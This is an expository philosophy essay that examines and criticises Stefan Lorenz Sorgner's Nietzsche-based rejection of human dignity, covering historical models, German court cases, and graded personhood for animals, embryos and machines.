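# Stefan Lorenz Sorgner's critique of human dignity

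## The idea of human dignity and Nietzsche's case against it

Human dignity is a special worth that its defenders ascribe to every human being and to no animal or thing. The first article of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, declares it inviolable, and many other constitutions appeal to it. Some philosophers and theologians trace this worth to reason or free will, others trace it to humans' creation in God's image, and a minority think that no such worth exists.

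Stefan Lorenz Sorgner belongs, with some qualifications, to that minority. He is a German philosopher and Nietzsche scholar, and a professor at John Cabot University in Rome. He is also a transhumanist, so he thinks people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits. His main work on the subject is *Menschenwürde nach Nietzsche* (2010), where *nach* means both "after" and "according to". In it, Sorgner describes four historical models of dignity and presents Nietzsche's criticism of them. He accepts much of this criticism, largely rejects the humanist idea of dignity, and argues instead for a posthumanist view of human beings.

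The book exists only in German, so people who don't read German know it through reviews and Sorgner's later papers. The most useful of these is *What does it Mean to Harm a Person* (2020), where he restates the book's central arguments with page references.

German journals of philosophy and medical ethics reviewed the book in 2012, and that October the Nietzsche Forum in Munich held an interdisciplinary meeting on the questions it had raised. The papers appeared in 2014 as *Umwertung der Menschenwürde* ("Revaluation of Human Dignity"), edited by Beatrix Vogel. In *Nietzsche al futuro*, a review of that volume, Rodríguez González (2017) called Sorgner's chapter the hinge of the whole discussion. He also remarked that the two constitutional lawyers who contributed did not address its central question, because they never doubted that the humanist idea of dignity could serve as a foundation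 for law.

### Four models of dignity

The four models appear to be those of Cicero, Giannozzo Manetti, Giovanni Pico della Mirandola and Immanuel Kant.

In Rome *dignitas* at first meant social rank. According to *Human Dignity from an Ethical Perspective*, Cicero (106–43 BC) changed the concept by basing dignity on the gift of reason. In *On Duties* he contrasts cattle, which feel only pleasure and rush towards it by instinct, with humans, whose minds feed on learning and reflection. He infers that a life of luxury is beneath our nature. Much of this came from the Stoics. In a chapter of *Mensch werden* (ed. Vogt and Frankenreiter, 2024), Maximilian Forschner explains that the Stoics based human dignity on *logos*: the ability to speak and argue in connected sentences, shape one's character, set goals and respect this ability in others. They also believed that a divine reason governs the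 world and that human reason has the same nature. Early in the fourth century Lactantius, an adviser to the emperor Constantine, combined Cicero's pagan idea of humanity with the Bible.

Manetti, a Florentine scholar and diplomat, wrote his treatise on the dignity and excellence of man in the early 1450s and dedicated it to King Alfonso of Aragon. Its first three books praise the human body, the soul and the two together, and the fourth answers the medieval writers who had dwelt on human misery. For Manetti, humans have dignity because God created them in his image and gave them a body fit for an immortal soul, and they show their excellence in what they build, paint and discover.

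In Pico's *Oration* (1486), by contrast, God gives Adam no fixed place or nature, so that Adam may sink to the level of the beasts or rise to that of the divine. Many modern readers, including transhumanists, take this as permission to remake oneself at will. In *Dignity and Freedom in Humanism, Transhumanism and Posthumanism*, Rosenkranzová (2025) considers this a misinterpretation. *The New Point of View on Pico's and Kant's Concept of Dignity* makes the related argument that the word "dignity" is marginal for Pico and refers to a spiritual path back to Adam's condition before the Fall. If this is right, freedom has a set goal for Pico, and his model is more religious than its popular version.

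Kant matters most to Sorgner, who devotes pages 82 to 108 of the book to him. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant divides everything that exists into persons and things. Things belong only to the world under the laws of nature. Persons belong to it too, because they have bodies and desires, but also to a world under laws of freedom, because they can act on principles they give themselves. Kant calls this capacity autonomy and bases dignity on it. Something of equal value can replace a thing, which therefore has a price, but a person's dignity is above all price and has no equivalent.

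Kant concludes from this division that nobody may use a person, oneself included, merely as a means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home, but not merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to the trip for reasons of her own. Someone who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender could not possibly agree to what is really going on.

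Sorgner describes this conception as "logocentric", centred on reason, rather than anthropocentric. Kant's criterion for being a person is rationality, not membership of our species. He says repeatedly that the moral law holds for all rational beings, and as a young man he speculated in print about the inhabitants of other planets. On Sorgner's account, the division becomes anthropocentric only in German law, where only humans count as persons. The distinction matters to Sorgner's argument because a defender of Kant is committed to the special standing of reason, which might exist outside humanity or be missing from some humans.

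Kant does not appeal to God to establish dignity, but Sorgner thinks Kant's account fits best with the traditional Christian view that only humans consist of a material body and an immaterial soul. In the printed version of a talk he gave at the Catholic Academy in Bavaria in November 2022, Sorgner (2023) traced this dualism in a single line through Plato, the Stoics, Descartes and Kant.

### Nietzsche's objections

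Nietzsche never wrote at length about human dignity, and his remarks on it come from different stages of his work. The earliest important one is in "The Greek State", a short essay he gave to Cosima Wagner in manuscript at Christmas 1872. He writes that modern people speak of the dignity of man and the dignity of labour, while the Greeks spoke of neither. The Greeks thought labour shameful because it serves only survival, and they admitted that the leisure of a few, from which art and culture grow, depended on the slavery of the many. In his view, modern societies depend on the same toil but cannot bear to admit it, and the talk of dignity consoles the people who do the work. Kant held that nobody may treat a person merely as a tool, because persons have dignity. Nietzsche ends the essay with the opposite view, that human beings as such have no dignity, rights or duties, and that an individual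 has dignity only as a tool of genius.

By 1888 Nietzsche's objection had become biological. In section 14 of *The Antichrist* he says that we no longer derive man from "spirit" or from a deity and have put him back among the animals. He considers humans the strongest animal because they are the most cunning, and their intellectual life a consequence of that cunning. He also denies that humans were the goal of evolution, since he places every living being at the same level of perfection. Descartes had treated animals as machines, and Nietzsche extends this view to humans. He says that anyone who subtracts the nervous system and the senses to arrive at "pure spirit" has miscalculated.

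A passage in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) supports Sorgner's critique less well. In section 25 of the third essay, Nietzsche observes that since Copernicus humans have lost faith in their dignity, their uniqueness and their irreplaceable position in the order of beings. He is diagnosing this loss rather than applauding it, although the passage resembles *The Antichrist*. It belongs to an attack on modern science as an ally of the "ascetic ideal", his term for a way of valuing that turns life against itself, and he counts scholars' satisfaction in belittling humanity as another symptom of this ideal. He worries that humans are now rolling away from the centre into nothing. Sorgner, by contrast, regards nihilism, the loss of binding highest values, as a real achievement worth defending, Rodríguez González reports, because it makes room for a new conception of dignity and of the person.

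On Sorgner's reading, Nietzsche replaces the division between body and soul with a view of all entities as constellations of "power-quanta". The idea comes mainly from notebooks of the late 1880s, where Nietzsche denies that the world consists of lasting things that first exist and then act. He describes the world instead as centres of force, each of which is nothing more than its effects on the others and its resistance to them. A stone, an ape and a human being are then arrangements of the same ingredients that differ in complexity and organisation. This view excludes a soul that stays the same beneath its activities, and any point at which nature stops and something else begins. The view is speculative, however. Nietzsche left most of it unpublished, scholars disagree about whether he meant it as a theory of the physical world, and a naturalist does not need it to deny that immaterial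 souls exist.

Nietzsche does see humans as peculiar. In section 13 of the third essay of the *Genealogy*, he describes man as "the sick animal", more uncertain and changeable than any other, and also as the great experimenter with himself. Sorgner reads the sickness as a capacity: humans do not have to follow their instincts at once. This capacity makes possible culture, technology and sublimation (redirecting a drive towards a higher goal). It also has a drawback, because instinct is often a better guide to a person's own interest than reflection is. Sorgner's reading is milder than the section itself, which deals with disgust at life and with the priests who manage it. But it has good support in the second essay, where Nietzsche traces the inner life to instincts that could no longer discharge themselves outwards and compares the resulting illness to pregnancy.

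Sorgner's reading is awkward for him because the ability to hold back from instinct is very close to what the older tradition prized. In "Conjectural Beginning of Human History" (1786), Kant describes how humans first departed from instinct and discovered that they could choose a way of life. In the last stage of his account, they come to see themselves as ends and sheep as a source of wool. Sorgner and Kant describe nearly the same trait but disagree about whether it places humans outside nature.

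### The argument from gradual difference

Sorgner's reasoning against dignity, as he restates it in 2020 and 2023, comes to this:

1. Human dignity presupposes a categorical difference, a difference in kind with no intermediate cases, between humans and everything else. Traditionally an immaterial element supplies it, such as a soul or a reason that stands outside the order of nature.
2. Humans share ancestors with the great apes, and naturalism is the more plausible view. On that view everything, the human mind included, belongs to the one natural world, so humans have no immaterial element.
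3. Only gradual differences, differences of degree, therefore separate human beings from great apes, plants and "maybe even stones".
4. The special worth of humans has lost its basis, and so has Kant's division between persons and things.

In his talk at the Catholic Academy, Sorgner said that a genetic mutation about 400,000 years ago made language possible, and that each child still has to acquire it through upbringing. He concluded that reason is part of the evolved body and not an "immaterial spark". He finds even the body's boundary unclear, since the body contains about 39 trillion non-human cells and only 30 trillion human ones.

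Without the division between persons and things, the ban on using a person merely as a means would need a new basis or have to be dropped. Sorgner considers whether the ban might extend to every entity, since no mere things would remain, and asks whether it would then be wrong to eat tuna or walk on grass. He also considers whether the ban may never have been universal. His example is a court sentencing a murderer to death, which seems to treat a person as an object. This example would not persuade Kant, who supported the death penalty on the ground that it treats the criminal as a responsible agent.

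The argument depends more on naturalism than on Darwin. The Catholic Church allows that the human body evolved but holds that God creates each soul directly, which no fossil could refute. Kant thought that the same action could have a complete natural explanation and still be free when considered from the agent's point of view, so his account of freedom was not a biological hypothesis. Naturalism excludes both positions, but it is a philosophical view, not a finding of evolutionary research. *The Old 'New' Dignitarianism* uses a debate between two Enlightenment philosophers to show that thinkers were already defending human dignity against naturalism in the eighteenth century, long before Darwin. Sorgner grants that many Germans still hold a traditional Christian view of the world, and he makes his conclusion conditional on a broadly naturalist outlook.

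The claim that dignity needs an immaterial element is also too strong historically. The Stoics, whom Sorgner places in the dualist tradition, held that the soul is itself a body, a warm breath that runs through the flesh, yet they distinguished sharply between rational and non-rational animals. This distinction depended on a cosmos governed by reason, in which human reason had a privileged share. A naturalist will reject that as well, so Sorgner can repair the premise by saying that dignity has always relied on some privilege that modern science does not recognise. But the revised premise only describes past theories, and leaves open whether someone could build a theory without such a privilege.

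The argument also infers from common descent that humans and other animals differ in standing only by degree, which does not follow. Evolution guarantees that intermediate creatures once existed between humans and the ancestors they share with chimpanzees, but those creatures are extinct, and a wide gap may still separate the species alive today. A gradual change in one quantity can also bring a sharp change in another, as when water cools steadily and then freezes. Sorgner himself describes a change of this kind in his account of language, where a mutation and a new form of upbringing together, in his words, brought the human being into existence.

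Equal status can follow even from a capacity that comes in degrees. John Rawls illustrated this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with a circle, whose interior points lie at different distances from the centre but are all equally inside it. People with very different powers of reasoning might likewise all have enough to count as moral persons, and differences above that minimum would not affect their status. Someone has to set that minimum, and a critic will ask why it is set where it is, but common ancestry does not show that there are no reasons for the choice.

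The threshold defence has more serious trouble accounting for every human being. Newborn children do not reason, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. If the threshold is an ability, it excludes some humans and may include some animals. If it is membership of the species, it covers all humans, but the defender must then explain why a biological classification should carry such moral weight. The older models avoided the problem by attributing a soul to every human, whether or not the person could exercise its powers. Sorgner has a strong point here because, although naturalism is compatible with important thresholds, it is hard to find one that includes all humans and only humans.

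The religious origin of dignity is a separate matter and proves little on its own, since people can come to a true belief for bad reasons. Nietzsche wrote in *The Gay Science* that even if a morality had grown out of an error, discovering this would not touch the question of its value. Sorgner goes beyond a claim about origins when he says that people created dualist humanism to establish structures of domination. He supports this with a reading of Plato's allegory of the cave, on which its contrast of light and dark gave rise to racism. This is weak evidence for so large a historical claim. The political record is mixed. Vogt and Frankenreiter, who write as Christian ethicists, concede that human rights were won more against the Church than by it.

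Nietzsche made a better argument from religion against the novelist George Eliot in *Twilight of the Idols*. Christianity is a system, he said, and whoever gives up the belief in God loses the right to Christian morality. Applied to dignity, the charge is that secular humanists have kept a conclusion after discarding its only premise. Some religious defenders of dignity agree that it depends on religion. At the Munich meeting, a contributor named Düsing cited Hegel's remark that the infinite value of the individual came into the world through Christianity, and Rodríguez González takes her to imply that a dignity with absolute validity needs a religious foundation. She and Nietzsche draw opposite conclusions from this dependence, but both would be mistaken if dignity could be justified by some other premise.

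### Dignity without metaphysics

Several philosophers have tried to keep Kant's ethics without his two worlds. On their reading, Kant describes two standpoints on a single world. A scientist explaining an action looks for its causes. A person deciding what to do cannot wait to see what the causes will produce, and has to look for reasons and regard the choice as open. Freedom belongs to this practical standpoint and requires no immaterial part of the self.

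Christine Korsgaard built an argument for the value of humanity on this basis in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that people act for reasons that depend on how they see themselves, for example as parents, citizens or friends. These roles could have been different, but behind them each of us is necessarily a reflective being who needs reasons to act at all. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing this capacity in herself and, because people can share reasons, in others too. Critics have objected most to the last step, since valuing my own reflective nature does not obviously commit me to valuing yours. The Kant scholar Oliver Sensen argues instead that dignity in Kant is a raised standing rather than a mysterious property inside persons, and that the duty to respect others comes directly from the moral law.

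If either approach works, Sorgner is wrong that the ban on using people merely as means must rest on a dualist doctrine about what kinds of being exist. But both approaches ascribe dignity only to reflective agents, so neither can explain the dignity of newborns, and Sorgner's description of Kant as logocentric applies equally to both.

A different proposal treats dignity as a status that human beings confer on one another for good historical reasons. The constitutional lawyers Böckenförde and Hufen both trace the first article of the Basic Law to the crimes of the Third Reich. On this proposal, dignity does not have to exist independently of people, and infants can have it as securely as adults. Sorgner has moved in this direction. In his chapter of the 2014 volume, as Rodríguez González summarises it, he finds Peter Singer's position on animals too radical and reserves dignity for humans,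 on the grounds that its recognition was a historical achievement and made liberal democracies possible. This position is much more conservative than the book's largely negative verdict.

The reviewer also identifies the difficulty with treating dignity as a historical achievement. People who speak of human dignity claim an absolute value that does not depend on convention. But even an admirable historical achievement is a convention, and people can withdraw it. This view therefore offers no guarantee of dignity to those who wanted one. The older theories may never have provided one either, since Christian societies kept slaves while believing in immortal souls.

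Nietzsche may have had his own conception of dignity. Annemarie Pieper, another contributor to the 2014 volume, reads him as destroying the old concept and giving it a new, earthly content, in which the worth of human beings lies in their continual effort to go beyond themselves. The best-known expression of this idea is the overhuman, Nietzsche's *Übermensch*. Rodríguez González sees a problem with this reading. For Nietzsche all life, from the worm upwards, strives beyond itself, so self-overcoming would not distinguish humans. He suggests that humans may be the only animals able to take charge of the process. This fits the passage on the sick animal and Nietzsche's praise in the *Genealogy* for the "sovereign individual", who has earned the right to make promises.

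This kind of dignity does not require a soul and is compatible with differences of degree. It is also unequal, because people overcome themselves to different extents and some hardly at all. It therefore resembles the Roman *dignitas* of rank more than the worth Kant ascribed to every rational being. It also provides no reason to protect people who have made nothing of themselves.

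## Truth, relativism and dignity in German law

The most disputed claim in *Menschenwürde nach Nietzsche* (p. 242), as paraphrased in English in Wikipedia's *Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, is that from a perspectivist standpoint the liberal idea of dignity is no closer to the truth than the views of Adolf Hitler or Pol Pot. Perspectivism is Nietzsche's view that all knowledge and value judgments come from some standpoint. Sorgner infers that nobody can step outside every standpoint to check which idea of human worth matches the world.

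Sorgner denies only that the liberal view is closer to the truth. He does not think that these views are equally good, or that it makes no difference which of them a society lives by. According to Rodríguez González, Sorgner holds in his chapter of the 2014 volume that the atrocities of the last hundred years should convince us of the need to respect human dignity, and that we must continue to recognize it no matter what. But since he does not consider the liberal view closer to the truth, he cannot say that the Nazis were mistaken about their victims, which is what most people who condemn them think.

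The comparison also leaves out that Hitler's view of human worth depended on false beliefs about matters of fact, namely race and a supposed Jewish conspiracy. The philosopher Manuel Knoll reads Nietzsche's perspectivism as a form of scepticism about morality that still leaves room for modest knowledge of human beings, language and history. On this reading, a Nietzschean could reject Nazi race theory as false while denying that dignity is a moral fact.

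Sorgner needs some knowledge of this kind himself. He rejects the immaterial soul because he finds naturalism more plausible, but if every philosophical judgement is only an interpretation, naturalism is no closer to the truth than Christianity. He seems to measure plausibility partly by agreement. According to Rodríguez González, he assumes that we should seriously doubt a philosophical position if most educated citizens of the day do not support it. This is a poor safeguard against the views he mentions on page 242, since hundreds of German academics signed a public declaration of loyalty to Hitler in November 1933.

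The anthropologist Paul Jorion (2022) attacks the claim in *Humanism and its Discontents*, a volume he edited. He argues that perspectivism leaves Sorgner unable to distinguish the humanist idea of dignity from the views of Hitler and Pol Pot, and that this is the fatal flaw of Sorgner's approach rather than its strength. Jorion thinks that in Western culture dignity amounts in practice to legal responsibility, which would be an odd basis for protecting small children, since they have none.

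Sorgner replied in the next chapter, "Dignity, Personhood, and the Sacred". He accuses his opponents of "aletheism", from the Greek word for truth, and compares it to racism and sexism. He says aletheists believe in a single truth and regard every other philosophical view as a monster to fight. He describes his own concept of the person as a fiction based on widely shared attitudes and does not claim that it is universally valid. Jorion answered with a chapter called "Truth? Still breathing!", and Sorgner closed the exchange with a fourth chapter.

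The comparison with racism confuses judging opinions with judging people. A racist wrongs people by treating them worse because of their descent, but someone can consider an opinion false without treating anyone worse for holding it. Liberal states tolerate many opinions that most of their citizens consider false.

Sorgner's argument is stronger when he defends freedom as an achievement without calling it true. Nyholm, in *The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, notes that Sorgner rejects universally valid moral principles and yet holds that everyone ought to enjoy negative freedom, which is freedom from interference by others or by the state. These views need not contradict each other, because people can be committed to a value, and want everyone to live under it, without thinking that it describes a feature of the world. Sorgner can point to what happened in countries without this freedom, and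 anyone who cares about the victims has a reason to agree with him. He cannot show a convinced Nazi that the Nazi is mistaken. A believer in moral truth can at least assert that the Nazi is mistaken, but would probably not persuade him either.

This defence weakens Sorgner's case against dignity. If freedom deserves protection because it is a historical achievement that people widely value, then so does dignity. He cannot object to dignity in law merely because nobody has shown it to be true.

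### The argument from state neutrality

Sorgner's main target is German law. Beatrix Vogel, the editor of the 2014 volume, discusses his criticisms in an introduction of more than a hundred pages. According to a review published by the Nietzsche Circle, she did so because she thought a wider German public urgently needed to debate them.

In the 2020 paper, Sorgner argues that the Basic Law took over Kant's division between persons and things, and with it an ontology, a view of what kinds of being exist. In this ontology, only humans belong to an immaterial world as well as the material one. By his figure, at least thirty per cent of Germans are naturalists, sceptics or atheists, who do not share this view. The courts still apply rules to them that depend on it, which he calls paternalistic. In his view, Germany should revise these rules because negative freedom is the basic norm of a liberal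 democracy. He also opposes writing the gradual view of humans and animals into law, because that would impose a different ontology on Christians. He concludes that the law should keep ontology and norms apart, and that citizens should settle their norms pragmatically, as agreements open to revision.

This is the most attractive part of Sorgner's critique, because it does not depend on any of Nietzsche's claims being true. A devout Christian who believes in the separation of church and state could accept it.

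The figure adds little to Sorgner's argument. He gives no source for it, and within a page he changes it from "at least thirty per cent" to "at least one third". Both are well short of the majority of educated citizens he appeals to in the 2014 volume. The figure also counts the wrong people, since many atheists believe in human dignity. It is unclear why the number should matter at all, because if the state may not impose an ontology, it may not impose one even on a single dissenter, and if numbers do count, the other two thirds can outvote the third.

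His first premise is more doubtful. Article 1 mentions neither Kant nor the soul. When the Parliamentary Council drafted it, Theodor Heuss, later the first federal president, called dignity an "uninterpreted thesis", which one person could understand theologically and another philosophically. At the Munich meeting, according to the Nietzsche Circle review, the former Federal Constitutional Court judge Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde similarly concluded that dignity is an open concept without fixed concrete applications. He and Friedhelm Hufen, the other constitutional lawyer there, shared a Kantian understanding of dignity, but Böckenförde included the unborn and Hufen did not.

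Sorgner could answer that an open concept is not neutral, because judges have to give it content and may take that content from Kant and Christianity. Rodríguez González gives him some support by arguing that the Kantian notion both lawyers took for granted continues the traditional Christian picture of the human being.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* on hijacked aircraft contains evidence for both sides. The judges wrote that the framers based dignity on the idea that human beings are by nature free to determine their own being, a claim about human nature that some naturalists would dispute. But the judges also held that every person has dignity, whatever their characteristics, accomplishments, or physical or mental state. This rule cannot simply be Kant's ontology in legal form, because Kant tied dignity to reason and the rule also covers people who will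 never be able to reason.

In the same paper, Sorgner wrongly attributes a rule about animals to the German constitution. He writes that the constitution acknowledges that animals are not objects and yet has people treat them like objects. The rule he describes is in section 90a of the Civil Code, an ordinary statute. It says that animals are not things and that special laws protect them, but that the provisions on things apply to them with the necessary changes unless another law provides otherwise. The constitution has obliged the state to protect animals since 2002, but it does not classify them.

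The slip barely weakens his complaint, because owners can still buy and sell animals. But section 90a fits poorly with his picture of German law as strictly dividing persons from things. Parliament created a category in between without settling any question about souls, just as the law treats companies as legal persons although no one supposes they have an inner life.

### Peep shows and hijacked aircraft

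Sorgner supports his argument with two cases in which, he says, German law relied on Kant's ban on treating a person merely as a means. The first is the ban on peep shows, which applies even if a dancer freely chooses to earn her living this way.

The ban works through trade law. As Grupp, Stelkens and Hellmich (2026) explain in *Peepshow (Lösungsvorschlag)*, a model answer for law students, the operator needs a permit under section 33a of the Trade Regulation Act and commits an offence by running the show without one. The authority refuses the permit on the ground that the show offends good morals. The facts of the exercise, published by the Freie Universität Berlin, include the usual reasoning that a "vending-machine effect" makes the show incompatible with the woman's dignity. Customers watch her from single cabins, where she cannot see them, and pay by inserting a coin, as if buying goods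 from a machine. In 1981 the Federal Administrative Court said that a performer's consent made no difference, because dignity matters beyond the individual who has it.

Sorgner's objection is strong here because the state is protecting the dancer's dignity against her own decision. But the objection does not require a new view of human beings. Grupp and colleagues argue from the Basic Law itself that freedom of occupation covers running a peep show. They reject the Federal Administrative Court's view that socially harmful occupations fall outside this freedom from the start. They think the legislature, not the courts, should decide which occupations to forbid.

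Kant's ban on using people merely as means also gives the court less support than Sorgner assumes. Philosophers disagree about what it forbids, and Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, finds problems with the main readings. Derek Parfit took Kant to forbid treating people in ways to which they could not rationally consent. That reading would permit pushing a heavy man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, because he could rationally agree to die to save five people in its path. Korsgaard asks whether the action itself makes consent impossible, as a false promise does. But then a surgeon who kills a healthy man for his organs is not using him merely as a means, since a radical altruist could consent to that. Onora O'Neill asks whether the people affected could agree to the principle behind the action. This covers too much, because someone who refuses to help a drowning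 man would count as using him, although she makes no use of him.

Kleingeld's own reading is that I use you merely as a means if you serve my ends and I do not, as a matter of moral principle, make this use conditional on your consent. You must actually consent to serving this particular end in this particular way, and consent obtained by deception or manipulation does not count. Your happening to agree is not enough. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who performs medical experiments on her victims. One victim agrees for the good of humanity, but the dictator still uses him merely as a means because she would have experimented on him anyway. Kleingeld also points out that Kant wrote of "using" people, and that influential English translations turned this into the broader word "treating", which Sorgner uses throughout.

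Kleingeld discusses Kant rather than German law, but by her test, a peep-show operator who on principle employs only women who freely agree, and lets them stop when they want to, does not use them merely as a means. Some dancers may be under pressure from a pimp, but that would be a reason to act against the pimp. A Kantian can still object that people must not use themselves merely as a means either, and Kleingeld accepts that this limits what they may consent to. Kant condemned even having a tooth removed to be transplanted into someone else's mouth, so he would hardly have approved of peep shows. But he considered such duties to oneself duties of virtue, which the state cannot enforce.

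The second case concerns a law of January 2005, which parliament passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in which an armed man circled above Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked light aircraft. The law allowed the defence minister to have a plane shot down if someone evidently meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could prevent this. Six people who often flew brought a complaint, and in February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void.

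Sorgner reports the result correctly but gives only half of the reasoning. The judges' first ground, which was unrelated to Kant, was that the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in disaster relief, so the federal parliament had no power to pass the provision. The Court relaxed this restriction in 2012, so the second ground is now the more important one. It combines the right to life with dignity, which generally forbids turning a person into "a mere object of the state". The judges thought the state would do this to innocent passengers if it killed them to save others. It made no difference that the passengers might have only minutes to live, since dignity does not depend on life expectancy. The judges did not object on this ground to shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board.

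On Kleingeld's definition, the air force would not be using the passengers, because shooting down the plane would work just as well if every passenger seat were empty. The heavy man on the bridge would be used, because his body stops the trolley. Kant's ban therefore does not settle the aircraft case. Shooting may still be wrong, since the ban is only one part of Kant's ethics, and Kleingeld notes that humiliation and contempt are impermissible even when nobody is used. The Court's understanding of dignity is also broad, and covers stigmatisation and persecution. A defender of the ruling can say that the law wronged the passengers by writing off their lives in advance, even if nobody used them.

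Sorgner's own standard, negative freedom, also leads to different verdicts on the two cases. It counts against the peep-show ban, which interferes with a woman who has harmed nobody, but in favour of the aircraft ruling, because the state could hardly interfere with a passenger more completely than by killing her. The people on the ground also have a claim to protection, but the threat to them comes from the hijackers.

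People's views about the soul also do not determine what they think of the ruling. A Catholic might accept the shooting because the deaths are a foreseen but unintended side effect, while an atheist might reject it because states should not kill innocent people. The ruling does not seem to commit either of them to an ontology.

Sorgner uses the example of execution to suggest that Kant's ban on treating people merely as means was never universal. But in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant insists that a court must punish a criminal because he has committed a crime, and never merely as a means to some other good, whether for him or for society. Kant also rejects a proposal to spare condemned prisoners who agree to dangerous medical experiments. His ban therefore rules out executing someone only to deter others, but allows an execution that is deserved. Many people find this doctrine repellent,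 but it is consistent. The example also has no bearing on German law, because the Basic Law abolished the death penalty.

### Whose freedom?

If Germany followed Sorgner's advice and its courts appealed only to negative freedom, they would still have to decide whose freedom to protect. A newborn, a patient in a coma and a chimpanzee can all suffer interference, and a judge needs to know which of them has a legal claim against that interference. The law cannot avoid this question by leaving it open, because those without a recognised claim would then be unprotected.

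Sorgner thinks people today agree that it is wrong to harm another person directly, but he calls it an open question who counts as a person. He proposes that we adopt plausible criteria for pragmatic purposes, knowing that they are contingent. But any criterion will be controversial. If the law protected beings according to their capacity to suffer, it would bind Christians who think that an embryo has a soul, just as the present law, on his account, binds naturalists. And if the law may adopt a contested criterion for practical reasons without endorsing the philosophy behind it, it may also adopt "every human being" as its criterion in the same way.

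It also matters whose agreement counts. Jorion observes that human groups have attributed dignity very differently, some to all living creatures and others only to members of their own religion, ethnic group or clan. Those excluded usually have no say in the decision. Sorgner expects judgements about moral status to change with the *Zeitgeist*. The framers of the Basic Law had lived through such a change, and in Article 79 they barred any later amendment to the principle of human dignity.

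## The moral standing of animals, embryos and machines

Sorgner proposes replacing dignity with graded personhood, in which a being's level of moral standing depends on how much it can suffer, regardless of its species. On this view, a chimpanzee can be a person, but a human embryo without a brain or nervous system cannot.

Like Sorgner's other norms, this criterion is an agreement open to revision. It rests on the widely shared judgement that less suffering is desirable. He calls the result an "as-good-as-it-gets ethics".

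Sorgner bases moral standing only on capacities that a being already has, and dismisses potential because nobody can be sure that it will unfold. Uncertainty is a weak reason, since a healthy newborn will almost certainly learn to think about its future. A better reason is that the potential for a status does not confer that status. A crown prince cannot sign laws, however likely he is to become king. Sorgner also has to explain why people under general anaesthetic keep their moral standing, although they temporarily cannot suffer. He could say that they still have the capacity to suffer because the drug only blocks a working brain, while an early embryo has no brain.

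Most abortions in Germany are illegal, although a woman who follows a set procedure goes unpunished. Sorgner considers this law harmful because it imposes a Christian view on people who do not share it. Graded personhood gives him another reason to object, since an early embryo cannot suffer. But by the same standard, a foetus should have some standing from the sixth month, when, according to medical research he cites, it has the physiological prerequisites for pain. He does not draw this conclusion, which would change little in practice because the German procedure covers only the first twelve weeks.

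### Singer and the mirror test

Sorgner takes the idea that suffering matters more than species from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who condemns favoring humans simply for being human as "speciesism". As Sorgner presents him, Singer holds that a person must be sentient, or able to feel, and self-conscious, or aware that it existed in the past and will probably exist in the future. On this account, self-conscious beings rank above those that live only in the present because they can suffer more.

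The idea that moral standing rises with the capacity to suffer is more Sorgner's than Singer's. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer holds that equal pains count equally, whoever feels them. Self-consciousness matters to him mainly because it makes killing worse, since a being that knows it has a future can want to live to see it. Sorgner may also be counting the same fact twice. Suppose a burn hurts a woman twice as much as it hurts a dog. Singer's principle already gives her burn twice the weight. If she also has a higher standing because she can suffer more, her burn gains weight again for the same reason.

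Some philosophers would accept a ranking of this kind. Gilabert's *Inclusive Dignity* cites Shelly Kagan's argument that we cannot simply assume that an interest has the same weight whoever has it. But Sorgner would still need to explain why the capacity to suffer, rather than intelligence or the ability to plan, should add to that weight.

The claim that self-consciousness always increases suffering is also doubtful. Sorgner applies it to circumcision, which Jewish boys undergo within days of birth and Muslim boys at any age up to thirteen. He considers it more severe for older boys because they are self-aware. But an older boy can also understand what is happening and know that the pain will pass. Singer himself points out that a wild animal cannot tell an attempt to capture it from an attempt to kill it, so it may find both equally terrifying.

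The mirror test is the usual test for self-consciousness. A researcher puts a mark on an animal's face and watches whether it uses a mirror to find the mark on its own body. Sorgner says that members of nine species besides humans have passed, including great apes, dolphins and elephants. He doubts the test is fair, because dogs fail it and may know themselves by smell rather than sight. He also notes that AI systems with sensors can pass, but only if someone first gives them information about their appearance.

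Sorgner writes on one page that about 65% of two-year-olds recognise themselves in a mirror, and on another that only 50% do. The higher figure comes from a 1972 study by Beulah Amsterdam and refers to children between 20 and 24 months old. He gives no source for the lower one. On either figure, many toddlers fail, so the test would be a poor way to decide who is a person. The count of nine species is also uncertain. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, had passed, but few people would rank a wrasse above a dog for that reason.

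### From humiliation to machines

Unlike Singer, Sorgner denies that a person must be sentient or self-conscious. He argues partly from the case of Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Sorgner thinks bodily pain probably requires an organic body, so Data would not be sentient. Neither would a human being who had moved her personality onto a hard disk, but Sorgner finds it implausible that she would stop being a person as a result.

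Sorgner's argument for the moral standing of machines starts from humiliation, which the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit places at the centre of his account of dignity. Someone who humiliates another person puts himself above her and shows contempt. She may feel nothing like the pain of a broken rib, but it hurts her to realise that he does not value her. This is Sorgner's example of cognitive suffering, which is pain that consists in understanding something.

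Sorgner says that about a hundred people worldwide were born unable to feel bodily pain. They learn to recognise their injuries and often react to them much as other people do. He argues that Singer would have to deny that they are persons, because they lack sentience.

This counterexample fails because people with the condition are sentient in Singer's sense. He uses "sentience" as shorthand for the capacity to suffer or to enjoy things, and these people are conscious and can be lonely, frightened or bereaved. They show only that a person need not feel bodily pain, which Singer never denied. Humiliation likewise shows only that suffering need not involve bodily pain, because the victim's distress is a conscious experience.

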